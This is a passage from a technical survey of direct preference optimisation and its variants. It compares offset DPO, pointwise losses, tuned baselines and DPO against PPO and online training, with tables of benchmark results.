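Here m is the DPO margin. This is the average DPO loss if a fraction ε of the preference labels were flipped. It is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1 the best margin is 2.2 instead of infinity. The pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(−m) − ε. At a margin of 3, this is 0.047 − 0.1 = −0.053, so training reduces the margin. The weakness of this correction is that it uses the same ε for every pair, although labelers are more likely to get a close call wrong than an obvious one.

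Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, address how strongly a label favours one response. DPO treats a slightly clumsy answer and a toxic one as equally good reasons for a rejection. Offset DPO subtracts a number from each margin that depends on the size of the difference:

L = −log σ(m − Δ), where Δ = α · f( score(chosen) − score(rejected) )

The scores can come from human ratings or a classifier. The function f is increasing, and setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. At a margin of 1, raising a pair's offset from 0 to 2 raises its weight from 0.27 to 0.73. SimPO's γ is also an offset, but it is the same for all pairs.

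Amini and colleagues derive the loss by adding Gumbel noise to each response's reward. The probability that the chosen response's noisy reward is higher is then exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(m), and the probability that it is higher by more than Δ is σ(m − Δ).

The offset adds information that is missing when each pair has only one label. If the data had many comparisons of every pair, with the preference sometimes reversed, DPO's margin would already settle at the true difference in reward, and an offset would push it past that difference.

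To compare the methods, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, varied the settings, and plotted each model's reward against its KL divergence from the SFT model. They counted the runs on the frontier, meaning those that no other run beat on both measures. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 preference pairs, offset DPO accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of these runs. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, its share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but 57% with 10,000. They conclude that offsets help most when data are limited. In the film-review test, the same classifier supplied both the offsets and the reward, which is more favourable than having only rough human ratings.

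### Pairwise and pointwise losses

DPO, IPO, SimPO and offset DPO are pairwise losses. They depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each response and pushes each score up or down regardless of the other. KTO has to be pointwise, because its data need not contain pairs. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, put three other losses from 2024 in this class, although all three use ordinary preference pairs:

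- Anchored preference optimization, zero variant (APO-Zero): −σ(s_c) + σ(s_r)
- Noise contrastive alignment (NCA): −log σ(s_c) − ½ log σ(−s_c) − ½ log σ(−s_r)
- Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO): −log σ(ρ_c − ρ_r) + (ρ_c − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_r + 1/(2β))²

As before, s is the implicit reward and ρ is the log-ratio without β. Cal-DPO is a hybrid because its first term is pairwise, but its two squared terms dominate at typical values.

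The difference matters for likelihood displacement. The table shows each loss at four possible policies, with β = 0.1, for a pair of responses that both start at a log-probability of −100.

| Chosen, rejected | DPO | APO-Zero | NCA | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100, −100 (start) | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 | 50.7 |
| −110, −140 | 0.049 | −0.251 | 1.479 | 1,450 |
| −90, −120 | 0.049 | −0.612 | 1.033 | 250 |
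| −95, −105 | 0.313 | −0.245 | 1.198 | 0.00005 |

As before, DPO has the same loss in the second and third rows, but all three pointwise losses are lower in the third. In the second row, NCA and Cal-DPO are higher than at the start. APO-Zero is lower, because the fall in the rejected response's likelihood outweighs the fall in the chosen one's, so a pointwise loss can also permit displacement.

The three losses also differ in how far they push each response's probability. NCA's terms for the chosen response are lowest when that response's implicit reward is log 2, or 0.69, while the term for the rejected response keeps falling as that response becomes less likely. Cal-DPO has a target for each response, and its loss is higher in the third row than at the start because both responses have moved past their targets of −95 and −105. APO-Zero has no targets, but its gradients shrink as the scores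 move away from zero.

A pointwise loss controls each score separately, so part of an update can raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together without changing their ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this uses up capacity that could have gone to pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

### Reducing the variants to a few choices

Several papers have tried to show that these losses are more similar than they appear. In generalized preference optimization, a framework Tang and others proposed in 2024, the loss is a convex function of the margin. The function −log σ gives DPO, a squared distance from a target gives IPO, and a hinge, which is zero once the margin is large enough, gives the comparison term of the 2023 method SLiC-HF. The framework covers only pairwise losses.

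Gorbatovski and colleagues use two choices, the score and whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise:

| Score | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to a reference model | DPO, IPO, SimPO | APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO |
| Log-odds | ORPO | ASFT |

SimPO belongs in the first row if we give it the uniform reference model described earlier. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) is similar to ORPO but pointwise. Its comparison term is −log σ(log odds(chosen)) − log σ(−log odds(rejected)). Applying σ to log-odds gives the probability, so this equals −log p(chosen) − log(1 − p(rejected)), which is the SFT loss plus a penalty on the rejected response.

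ORPO's comparison term contains the same two pieces, plus a third that depends on both probabilities. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore argue that its separate SFT term may be redundant. To train ORPO and ASFT with the same procedure as the other losses, they drop the SFT term from both, run SFT as a separate stage first, and multiply the log-odds by a parameter β.

Tutunov and colleagues derive variants of DPO by replacing the reference model with other priors, and they include SimPO among these variants. Its prior is proportional to π_θ(y | x)^(1 − 1/|y|), times a factor for the target margin. Dividing the policy's probability by this prior leaves π_θ(y | x)^(1/|y|), whose logarithm is SimPO's average log-probability. The algebra is correct, but this prior depends on the policy being trained, while their derivation of the optimal policy holds the prior fixed. The derivation therefore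 does not show that SimPO optimises a KL-penalised objective in the way DPO does. The argument is stronger for variants with a fixed prior, such as the one that discourages long responses.

Liu and colleagues sort a much larger literature under four headings: data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. This helps readers find related work, but it does not show how to convert one loss into another.

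Newer losses don't always fit these grids. Mouiche and Bahi's gated DPO (2026) has the pairwise form, with a difference of scores inside σ. But its gate depends on the rejected response's probability, so adding the same amount to both log-ratios changes the loss, as it would for a pointwise method.

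## Why new methods are compared with DPO, and what fair comparisons find

Papers that propose a new preference-training loss nearly always compare it with DPO. The comparison is easy to set up because most competing methods train on the same preference pairs, and a typical variant changes only one or two lines of DPO's code. Liu and colleagues say DPO spread rapidly because of its low cost and stability.

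Researchers can also download preference data, an SFT model to start from and training code. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, released a framework in which 51 algorithms share the code for loading models, ordering data and updating weights, so adding a method means writing one loss function. The runs are also short and cheap. Each run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and Li puts the total cost of about 240 runs, on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at roughly $705.

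Researchers also compare new methods with DPO because some differ from it in only one term. IPO applies a different function to the margin, and offset DPO subtracts a number from it. If two runs share the starting model and the data, researchers can attribute a difference in results to that term. PPO is a worse baseline for this purpose because any of its extra components could explain the difference.

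But changing the loss also changes which settings work best. With β = 0.1, a difference of 30 between DPO's two log-ratios gives a margin of 3. SimPO uses average log-probabilities per token, where a difference of 1 is already large, but the same β gives a margin of only 0.1. An experiment that holds every setting fixed may therefore compare one loss near its best with another far from it.

### The usual test bed

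Much of the work since 2024 uses the same set-up. Researchers start from a model such as Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, fine-tune it on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, and then train it on about 61,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs. They report win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and often a score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers a judge model grades out of 10.

A shared test bed makes papers easier to compare, but it covers a narrow range of training data. When Djuhera and colleagues had a language model sort UltraFeedback's prompts by task, 49% were requests for information. Editing, role-play, brainstorming and planning typically make up only 2–6% each of the datasets they examined. GPT-4 models also both rate the responses in UltraFeedback and judge those in AlpacaEval, so shared biases can inflate win rates.

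Scores also depend on the judge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared DPO settings using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge for AlpacaEval and Qwen3.5 27B as the judge for Arena-Hard. The paper warns readers not to compare these scores with its final results, which came from GPT judges.

Another problem with MT-Bench is that scores bunch near the top. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO scores 8.56 and a variant called I-DPO scores 8.55, although I-DPO is 1.8 and 1.4 points ahead on the other two benchmarks. The bunching may be partly due to the judge, since Gorbatovski and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 as the judge and got scores of only 4.96 to 5.52 for their preference-trained 8B models.

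### How a comparison can mislead

The simplest problem is noise. At a win rate of 25% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 805), or about 1.5 points. For two models with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a lead must exceed about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level. But both models answer the same prompts, so some of the error cancels. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a lead of 3 points is enough. Length control reduces the noise further, to a standard error of about 0.8 points in the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues.

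Many published gains are close to these thresholds. For instance, *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a 12% relative improvement in win rate over an earlier variant, AlphaDPO, on a Mistral instruction model. If AlphaDPO's win rate were 30%, that would be a gain of 3.6 percentage points.

These calculations cover only the variation from the choice of test prompts, and training adds more. Two of Li's DPO runs on a 3B model differed only in the random seed but scored 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K.

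Unequal tuning is worse than noise because it consistently favours the method that was tuned more. Suppose a new loss is as good as DPO, and its developers try 20 settings, report the best one, and run DPO once. With a standard error of 1.5 points and independent errors, the new loss will appear to lead by 2.8 points on average. Testing every run on the same prompts makes this lead smaller, but the calculation also assumes that the single DPO run used settings as good as the others. It probably didn't, which would make the lead larger. Across six combinations of model and task, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, and the best learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. The common default of β = 0.1 was best in only one of the six.

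Differences in SFT can also pass for differences between losses. ORPO in its original form includes an SFT term and starts from the base model, while DPO follows a separate SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways to see how much this matters:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO with its SFT term, from the base model | 14.8% | 10.3% |
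| ORPO with its SFT term, after an SFT stage | 13.4% | 9.3% |
| ORPO without its SFT term, after an SFT stage | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| DPO, after an SFT stage | 23.4% | 20.0% |

In its original form, ORPO trails DPO by almost 9 points when scores are controlled for length. Adding an SFT stage doesn't help unless the SFT term is also removed from the loss, which closes the gap. SFT on about 10% of UltraChat was enough for every loss to reach at least 95% of its full-data score. Below 5%, DPO and IPO generally held up better than the others.

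The last two rows also show that the winner can depend on the metric. ORPO is ahead with length control and DPO is ahead without it, which suggests that DPO's answers were longer.

Unequal settings can also make DPO look better than it is. *Aligning to What?* (2025) finds DPO ahead of ORPO and a reinforcement learning method, but nearly all the DPO runs used the RMSProp optimizer, while the other methods used AdamW. ORPO's average reward of 0.062 was no higher than the original Llama 3 model's, so ORPO may have been run with poor settings.

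### Eight losses tuned in the same way

The most careful comparison so far is by Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026). They tested four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). Within each experiment, they used the same starting SFT model and the same training pairs for every loss. They ran ORPO and ASFT in their two-stage forms, with a tunable β.

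For most losses, they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) with Llama 3.2 3B, for UltraFeedback with Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and for mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. The whole study took 651 GPU-days.

Tuning β alone made a large difference. At the learning rate that suited β = 1, choosing a better β raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. Without tuning β, ASFT would have looked ineffective, winning only about 44% of comparisons, not far above the untuned SFT model's 35.6%. On AlpacaEval with the 8B model, the gains were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

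The table gives the results for each loss at its best settings. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, and the last column is the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 35.6% | 5.02% | 10.27% | 2.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.43% | 26.82% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
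| IPO | 91.4% | 11.24% | 28.18% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.56% | 27.65% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 10.67% | 28.25% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 10.36% | 23.15% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 10.33% | 23.21% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.62% | 23.19% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 10.63% | 20.82% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

TL;DR is too easy a task to rank the methods. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each model with reference summaries, so each model's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Seven of the eight loss functions score within 2.4 points of one another, a difference of 12 summaries. Only ASFT falls outside that range, and its gap to DPO is about two standard errors.

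In their introduction, Gorbatovski and colleagues say that after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse, but in their 8B results DPO comes last of the four pairwise losses on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. ORPO leads it by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, where the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 if the errors are independent. SimPO leads it by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 5.2 on the same assumption. Both leads are compatible with no difference, so "similarly" is a fair description of what the data can distinguish. But the data are also compatible with a SimPO lead of five points on Arena-Hard, so they don't prove that the methods are equally good.

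The tuning was not quite equal either. At 8B, SimPO was tested with seven values of β at one learning rate, while DPO was tested with 18 combinations of settings. But DPO did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher one might have raised its score. ORPO's first place on AlpacaEval depends on a single good setting. Averaged over each method's three best settings, IPO scores 27.1%, SimPO 27.0%, DPO 26.2% and ORPO 25.7%.

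The Mistral 7B results are a clearer example of a method doing well on only one benchmark. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 22.3% against 15.9% for IPO, and their intervals don't overlap. But IPO had the highest length-controlled score on AlpacaEval, 24.5% against 23.1% for SimPO. A researcher could therefore present either method as the best by choosing which benchmark to report.

Meng, Xia and Chen originally reported that SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval and 7.5 on Arena-Hard for Llama 3 8B after SFT. Here, on Llama 3.1 8B with the same datasets, it wins by 0.8 and 2.5. DPO scores 26.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.2% in the SimPO paper. The starting models differ slightly, so tuning may not explain all of the change, but a better DPO baseline seems to remove much of SimPO's advantage.

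The results in mathematics, where a program rather than a judge checks the answers, support the introduction's claim well. DPO has the highest average among the eight losses with both Qwen models, though ORPO matches it at 14B to within rounding error. SimPO trails DPO by 1.3 points at both sizes, despite a far larger hyperparameter search that also covered its target margin. SimPO's best β was 20, the largest value tried, so a larger one might do better.

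### Pairwise against pointwise

The clearest difference at 8B is between pairwise and pointwise losses, with the pairwise ones ahead by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The most informative comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, because both use log-odds and differ only in that ORPO is pairwise and ASFT is pointwise. ORPO leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval.

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the pairwise-pointwise split with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and this split gives the largest gap on every 8B benchmark, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. At 3B, the split also gives the largest gap on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval without length control, but not on length-controlled AlpacaEval (p = 0.057) or MT-Bench (p = 0.443).

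They also put the scoring rule from another method, AlphaPO, into a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On mathematics, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points at 14B but by only 0.2 at 7B.

Their explanation is that pointwise losses make the model use capacity to remove shifts that affect every response to a prompt equally. They illustrated this with a tiny network that had to give the better of two numbers a higher score. For half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to both numbers, which doesn't change which is better. All losses reached the same accuracy without the shift. When it was added, the pointwise losses were less accurate with three hidden units, but caught up with more than four. This would explain why the two groups perform alike on TL;DR, an easy task, and differ on UltraFeedback at 8B.

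The evidence for this explanation from real models is weaker. Scores from the 8B pairwise models contained larger prompt-level shifts, as the explanation predicts, but the 3B results were mixed. Also, at 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

### Other comparisons

Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants on preference pairs made from GSM8K's training problems, repeating each run with five seeds, which few comparisons do. DPO averaged 49.8% on the GSM8K test. None of the variants was significantly better after correction for the 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

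The lack of significant winners is weaker evidence than it sounds. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPOP 53.6%, leads of about 4 points. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a test this strict has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap is at least about 7 points. Li's estimate that the design can detect gaps of 1 point is far too optimistic. The data also contain an unresolved inconsistency. A bug had stopped the random seed from affecting the order of the training data, and 12 of the 20 methods finished with identical losses under all five seeds, yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds.

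SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings. Li says that each variant ran with its published defaults, but he lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, while the SimPO paper recommends a β of 2 to 2.5. With Li's settings, the weight on a pair stays above 0.5 until the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Chosen tokens would then be about 150 times as likely as rejected tokens on average, a gap that training would in effect never reach. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the required difference in log-probability is 0.5.

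With the same settings, however, SimPO came first on the 7B model, with 85.8% on GSM8K against 83.9% for DPO, 81.4% for IPO and 80.2% for KTO. Li attributes the reversal to model size and recommends SimPO at this scale. SimPO's lead over DPO is 26 problems out of 1,319. The seed bug made each method's repeated 7B runs identical for SimPO and DPO, so the comparison is between one run of each. Formatting also affects the scores, since SimPO's drops by 4.9 points under a looser rule for finding the answer in the text.

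Li's most useful finding for designing comparisons may be that the spread between methods depends heavily on the test. A benchmark far from the training data can hide differences between methods. At 1.5B parameters, five methods, including SFT and a reinforcement learning method, differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task used for training, but by only 0.54 points on MATH.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO with SimPO and KTO, starting from the same SFT models and using a reward model as the ground truth for labelling pairs. In one setting with two responses per prompt, DPO had the highest win rates in both evaluations (81.7% and 82.2%), followed by SimPO (79.6% and 77.0%) and KTO (68.9% and 68.2%). However, SimPO's average reward was almost the same as DPO's (5.79 against 5.81 in the first evaluation).

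In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied when preference training works. They tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks after SFT, without SFT, and starting from an instruction-tuned model. Small subsets of the training data often gave nearly the full benefit. The methods improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning, and starting from an instruction-tuned model made answers more truthful. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that this study used a fixed β and one model size, so it is less useful for ranking the losses.

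### What a DPO baseline should report

A DPO baseline is informative only if readers can tell how thoroughly the researchers tuned it. The researchers should give DPO and the new method a similar number of tuning runs and report every β and learning rate they tried for each. If the best setting is at the edge of the range they tried, they should extend the range. Both methods should start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same data, optimizer and number of epochs, unless the researchers tune these separately for each method.

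Researchers also need to choose settings without looking at test scores. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose DPO's settings and stopping point by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and used AlpacaEval only afterwards. Loss on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for win rate. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes from one family on a dense grid of settings, and found that the settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark scores. He concludes that DPO needs separate tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation.

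The results should include the average response length, win rates with and without length control, and the exact version of the judge. A second judge, or a task with checkable answers, guards against bias from a single judge model. The error bar should be on the difference between the two methods, calculated prompt by prompt, and reported with scores from several training seeds.

Testing every combination of six values of β and four learning rates would take 600 to 1,200 GPU-hours, not counting repeats, at the speeds Gorbatovski and colleagues report for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Mahadik found that checkpoints from partway through training give an indication of which settings will do well, so researchers can stop many of these runs early.

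## DPO compared with reinforcement learning and with training on fresh samples

DPO was designed to replace PPO. Comparing the two is harder than comparing DPO with another loss on the same pairs, because PPO has extra components and more can go wrong in a run. Published results have depended heavily on how well each team ran PPO.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier both labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. Across 22 training runs, with four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, they measured each model's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. At every level of KL divergence, the best DPO models had higher average reward than the best PPO models, even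 when PPO used the classifier's score as its reward.

DPO's win over PPO trained on the classifier's score suggests that the PPO runs were badly optimised. That score is the true reward in this experiment, so PPO was maximising exactly what the experiment measures, with more information than DPO gets from labelled pairs. If PPO had found its optimum, DPO could at best have matched it.

The original DPO paper compared the two methods by training GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57%. Both figures are for a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, the PPO model's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while the DPO model's fell much less.

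People who compared the two models' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. If each of the 272 respondents gave one verdict, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 64%. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked about conciseness and 47% when it didn't. On news articles, which were not part of the preference training, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

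For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used a publicly available PPO model instead of training their own. They found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base model, Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in for good PPO training, they sampled 128 responses from an SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, without needing 128 samples per question.

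In the 2023 experiments, DPO beat a PPO model that hadn't improved on its base model. This doesn't show that DPO is better than PPO, because it was one poor PPO run and OpenAI had already reported large gains from PPO with InstructGPT. The experiments are better evidence that DPO gave good results with almost no tuning, which few groups could then manage with PPO.

### Stronger PPO baselines

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* how easy it is to end up with a weak PPO baseline. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases, and added three changes to PPO one after another. The table gives the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved.

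| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

An advantage measures how much better a response did than the value model predicted, and normalising puts the advantages in a batch on a common scale. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to the SFT model throughout training. Without these changes, PPO produced a model that scored less than half as high as the SFT model. The changes mattered far less on Anthropic-HH dialogues, where they raised PPO's score from a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. The SFT model scored 0.532.

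They then compared this tuned PPO with DPO and with iterative DPO, which trains on new responses from the model. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, reward model's score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
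| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 compared the dialogue responses directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties.

The large margins on code deserve some suspicion. The DPO model for CodeContests wrote meaningless fragments after one epoch, although the SFT model it started from could solve some of the problems. That failed run is poor evidence of what DPO can do with suitable data and settings. PPO didn't always improve on SFT either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, the PPO model solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

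The choice of DPO run also affects the safety comparison. The DPO model in the table scored −2.86 for helpfulness, below PPO's 1.69. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues removed only the pairs in which both responses were unsafe. DPO then scored 2.46, above PPO, but only 80.8% of that model's responses were safe.

Their theoretical argument concerns the problem from the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where a policy can minimise the DPO loss while favouring a response absent from the data. They prove that any policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises it. In their counterexample, the missing response has a reference probability of exactly zero, so PPO can't favour it without an infinite KL penalty. DPO's derivation rules out such zeros, but the earlier example has the same problem without them.

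The proof shows that such a policy is possible, but not that training tends to find it. To test this in practice, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. With DPO, the probability of one response that was missing from the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

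### Data, algorithm and reward model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B after SFT and changed one part of the training at a time. For each of five preference datasets, they trained a model with DPO, then fitted a reward model to the same pairs and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO had the higher average score with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7 (p < 0.05).

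By category, PPO led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. Ivison and colleagues suggest this may explain the gain in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm:

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
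| From the worst to the best of 14 datasets, with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| From DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| From a 13B to a 70B reward model, with PPO | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Replacing some of the PPO prompts with mathematics and coding prompts | 62.8 → 62.4 |

The small gain from the 70B reward model is surprising because that model was much better at picking good responses. When each reward model chose the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the larger one raised the average score by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. The policy trained with PPO showed little of this improvement.

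PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labelled responses, which ordinary DPO can't do. With the 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. This worked only when the reward model could accurately score responses to the new prompts. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, using prompts from outside UltraFeedback made the results worse.

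PPO's small lead doesn't appear in every comparison. In the Tülu 3 tests later in 2024, both PPO runs scored below the best length-normalised DPO run, although DPO had more tuning.

### Sampling responses during training

DPO and PPO differ in two ways at once, in the loss and in the source of the responses. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the DPO loss and replacing the fixed pairs with fresh samples:

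1. Fit a reward model to the existing preference pairs.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score them with the reward model, and take the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these new pairs.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

Fully online DPO returns to step 2 after every batch. Iterative DPO does so only after a whole round of training, often with the latest policy as the new reference model. Semi-online DPO, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies, lies between the two. It samples from a copy of the policy and updates that copy at intervals, so generation doesn't need new weights after every training step. In all three versions, a judge model or a program that runs test cases can replace the reward model.

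Fresh samples can fix a gap in the data's coverage, the range of responses that appear in the pairs. In the earlier example, the dataset compared A with B and never included C, so a policy with probabilities of 0.09, 0.41 and 0.50 had the same loss as the true optimum. Half of the pairs sampled from this policy will compare C with A or B. The policy's implicit rewards imply that people prefer B to C only 43% of the time, but the true rate is 73%. Training on the new pairs corrects this error and lowers C's probability. In general, responses that gain probability under the policy are sampled and labelled more often.

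This protection depends on the labels. If they come from a reward model that learned only from comparisons of A with B, its score for C is a guess. A high score would make C even more likely, although PPO and online DPO both somewhat discourage the model from moving away from the reference model. Fresh samples work best when the reward model also scores responses outside its training data accurately.

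Yuda Song and others made the coverage argument precise in a 2024 proof, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues summarise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They proved that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need broader preference data than online RLHF to guarantee a good policy, because they can't otherwise control drift from the reference model. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, a closer match between the data and the policy helped. DPO produced 55.4% safe responses when it started from a general SFT model, and 71.8% when they first fine-tuned that model on safe responses from the preference data. Iterative DPO reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

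### Coverage is only part of the explanation

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the coverage explanation directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that only the source of the responses differed. Their policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, instead of people, to label the original data and judge the results. They then trained a smaller preference model on those labels and used its preferences to train the online policies.

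On all four datasets, the online policies generally won more often than offline policies with the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best win rates were higher. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse as they moved further from the SFT model.

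They then saved every pair generated during an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. Although the responses and labels were the same, on most of the datasets the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training. It came close to the online policy only on data from Chatbot Arena. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the policy worse.

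So it matters both whether and when a response appears in training. A pair that a well-trained policy would generate may be of little use to a policy that has just started training. Light shuffling does little harm, which suggests that slightly outdated samples are nearly as useful as fresh ones. This is encouraging for semi-online training.

Better responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each offline pair came from the final online policy, training barely improved on the SFT model. Results were better when at least one response came from the SFT model. DPO can't strictly require such a response, since Olmo 3 gained a great deal from pairs written by other models, but the result supports keeping the data close to the policy where possible.

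Tang and colleagues also found that online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they were worse at ranking them. Online policies ranked fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, while offline policies ranked 60–70% correctly. The gap in quality narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards, and the simulated labels are more consistent than people's would be.

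### Why a reward model might help

Fresh samples add no new information about what people prefer if the labels come from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO give the same result under ideal conditions: the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, the policy can represent the optimum, and training finds that optimum exactly.

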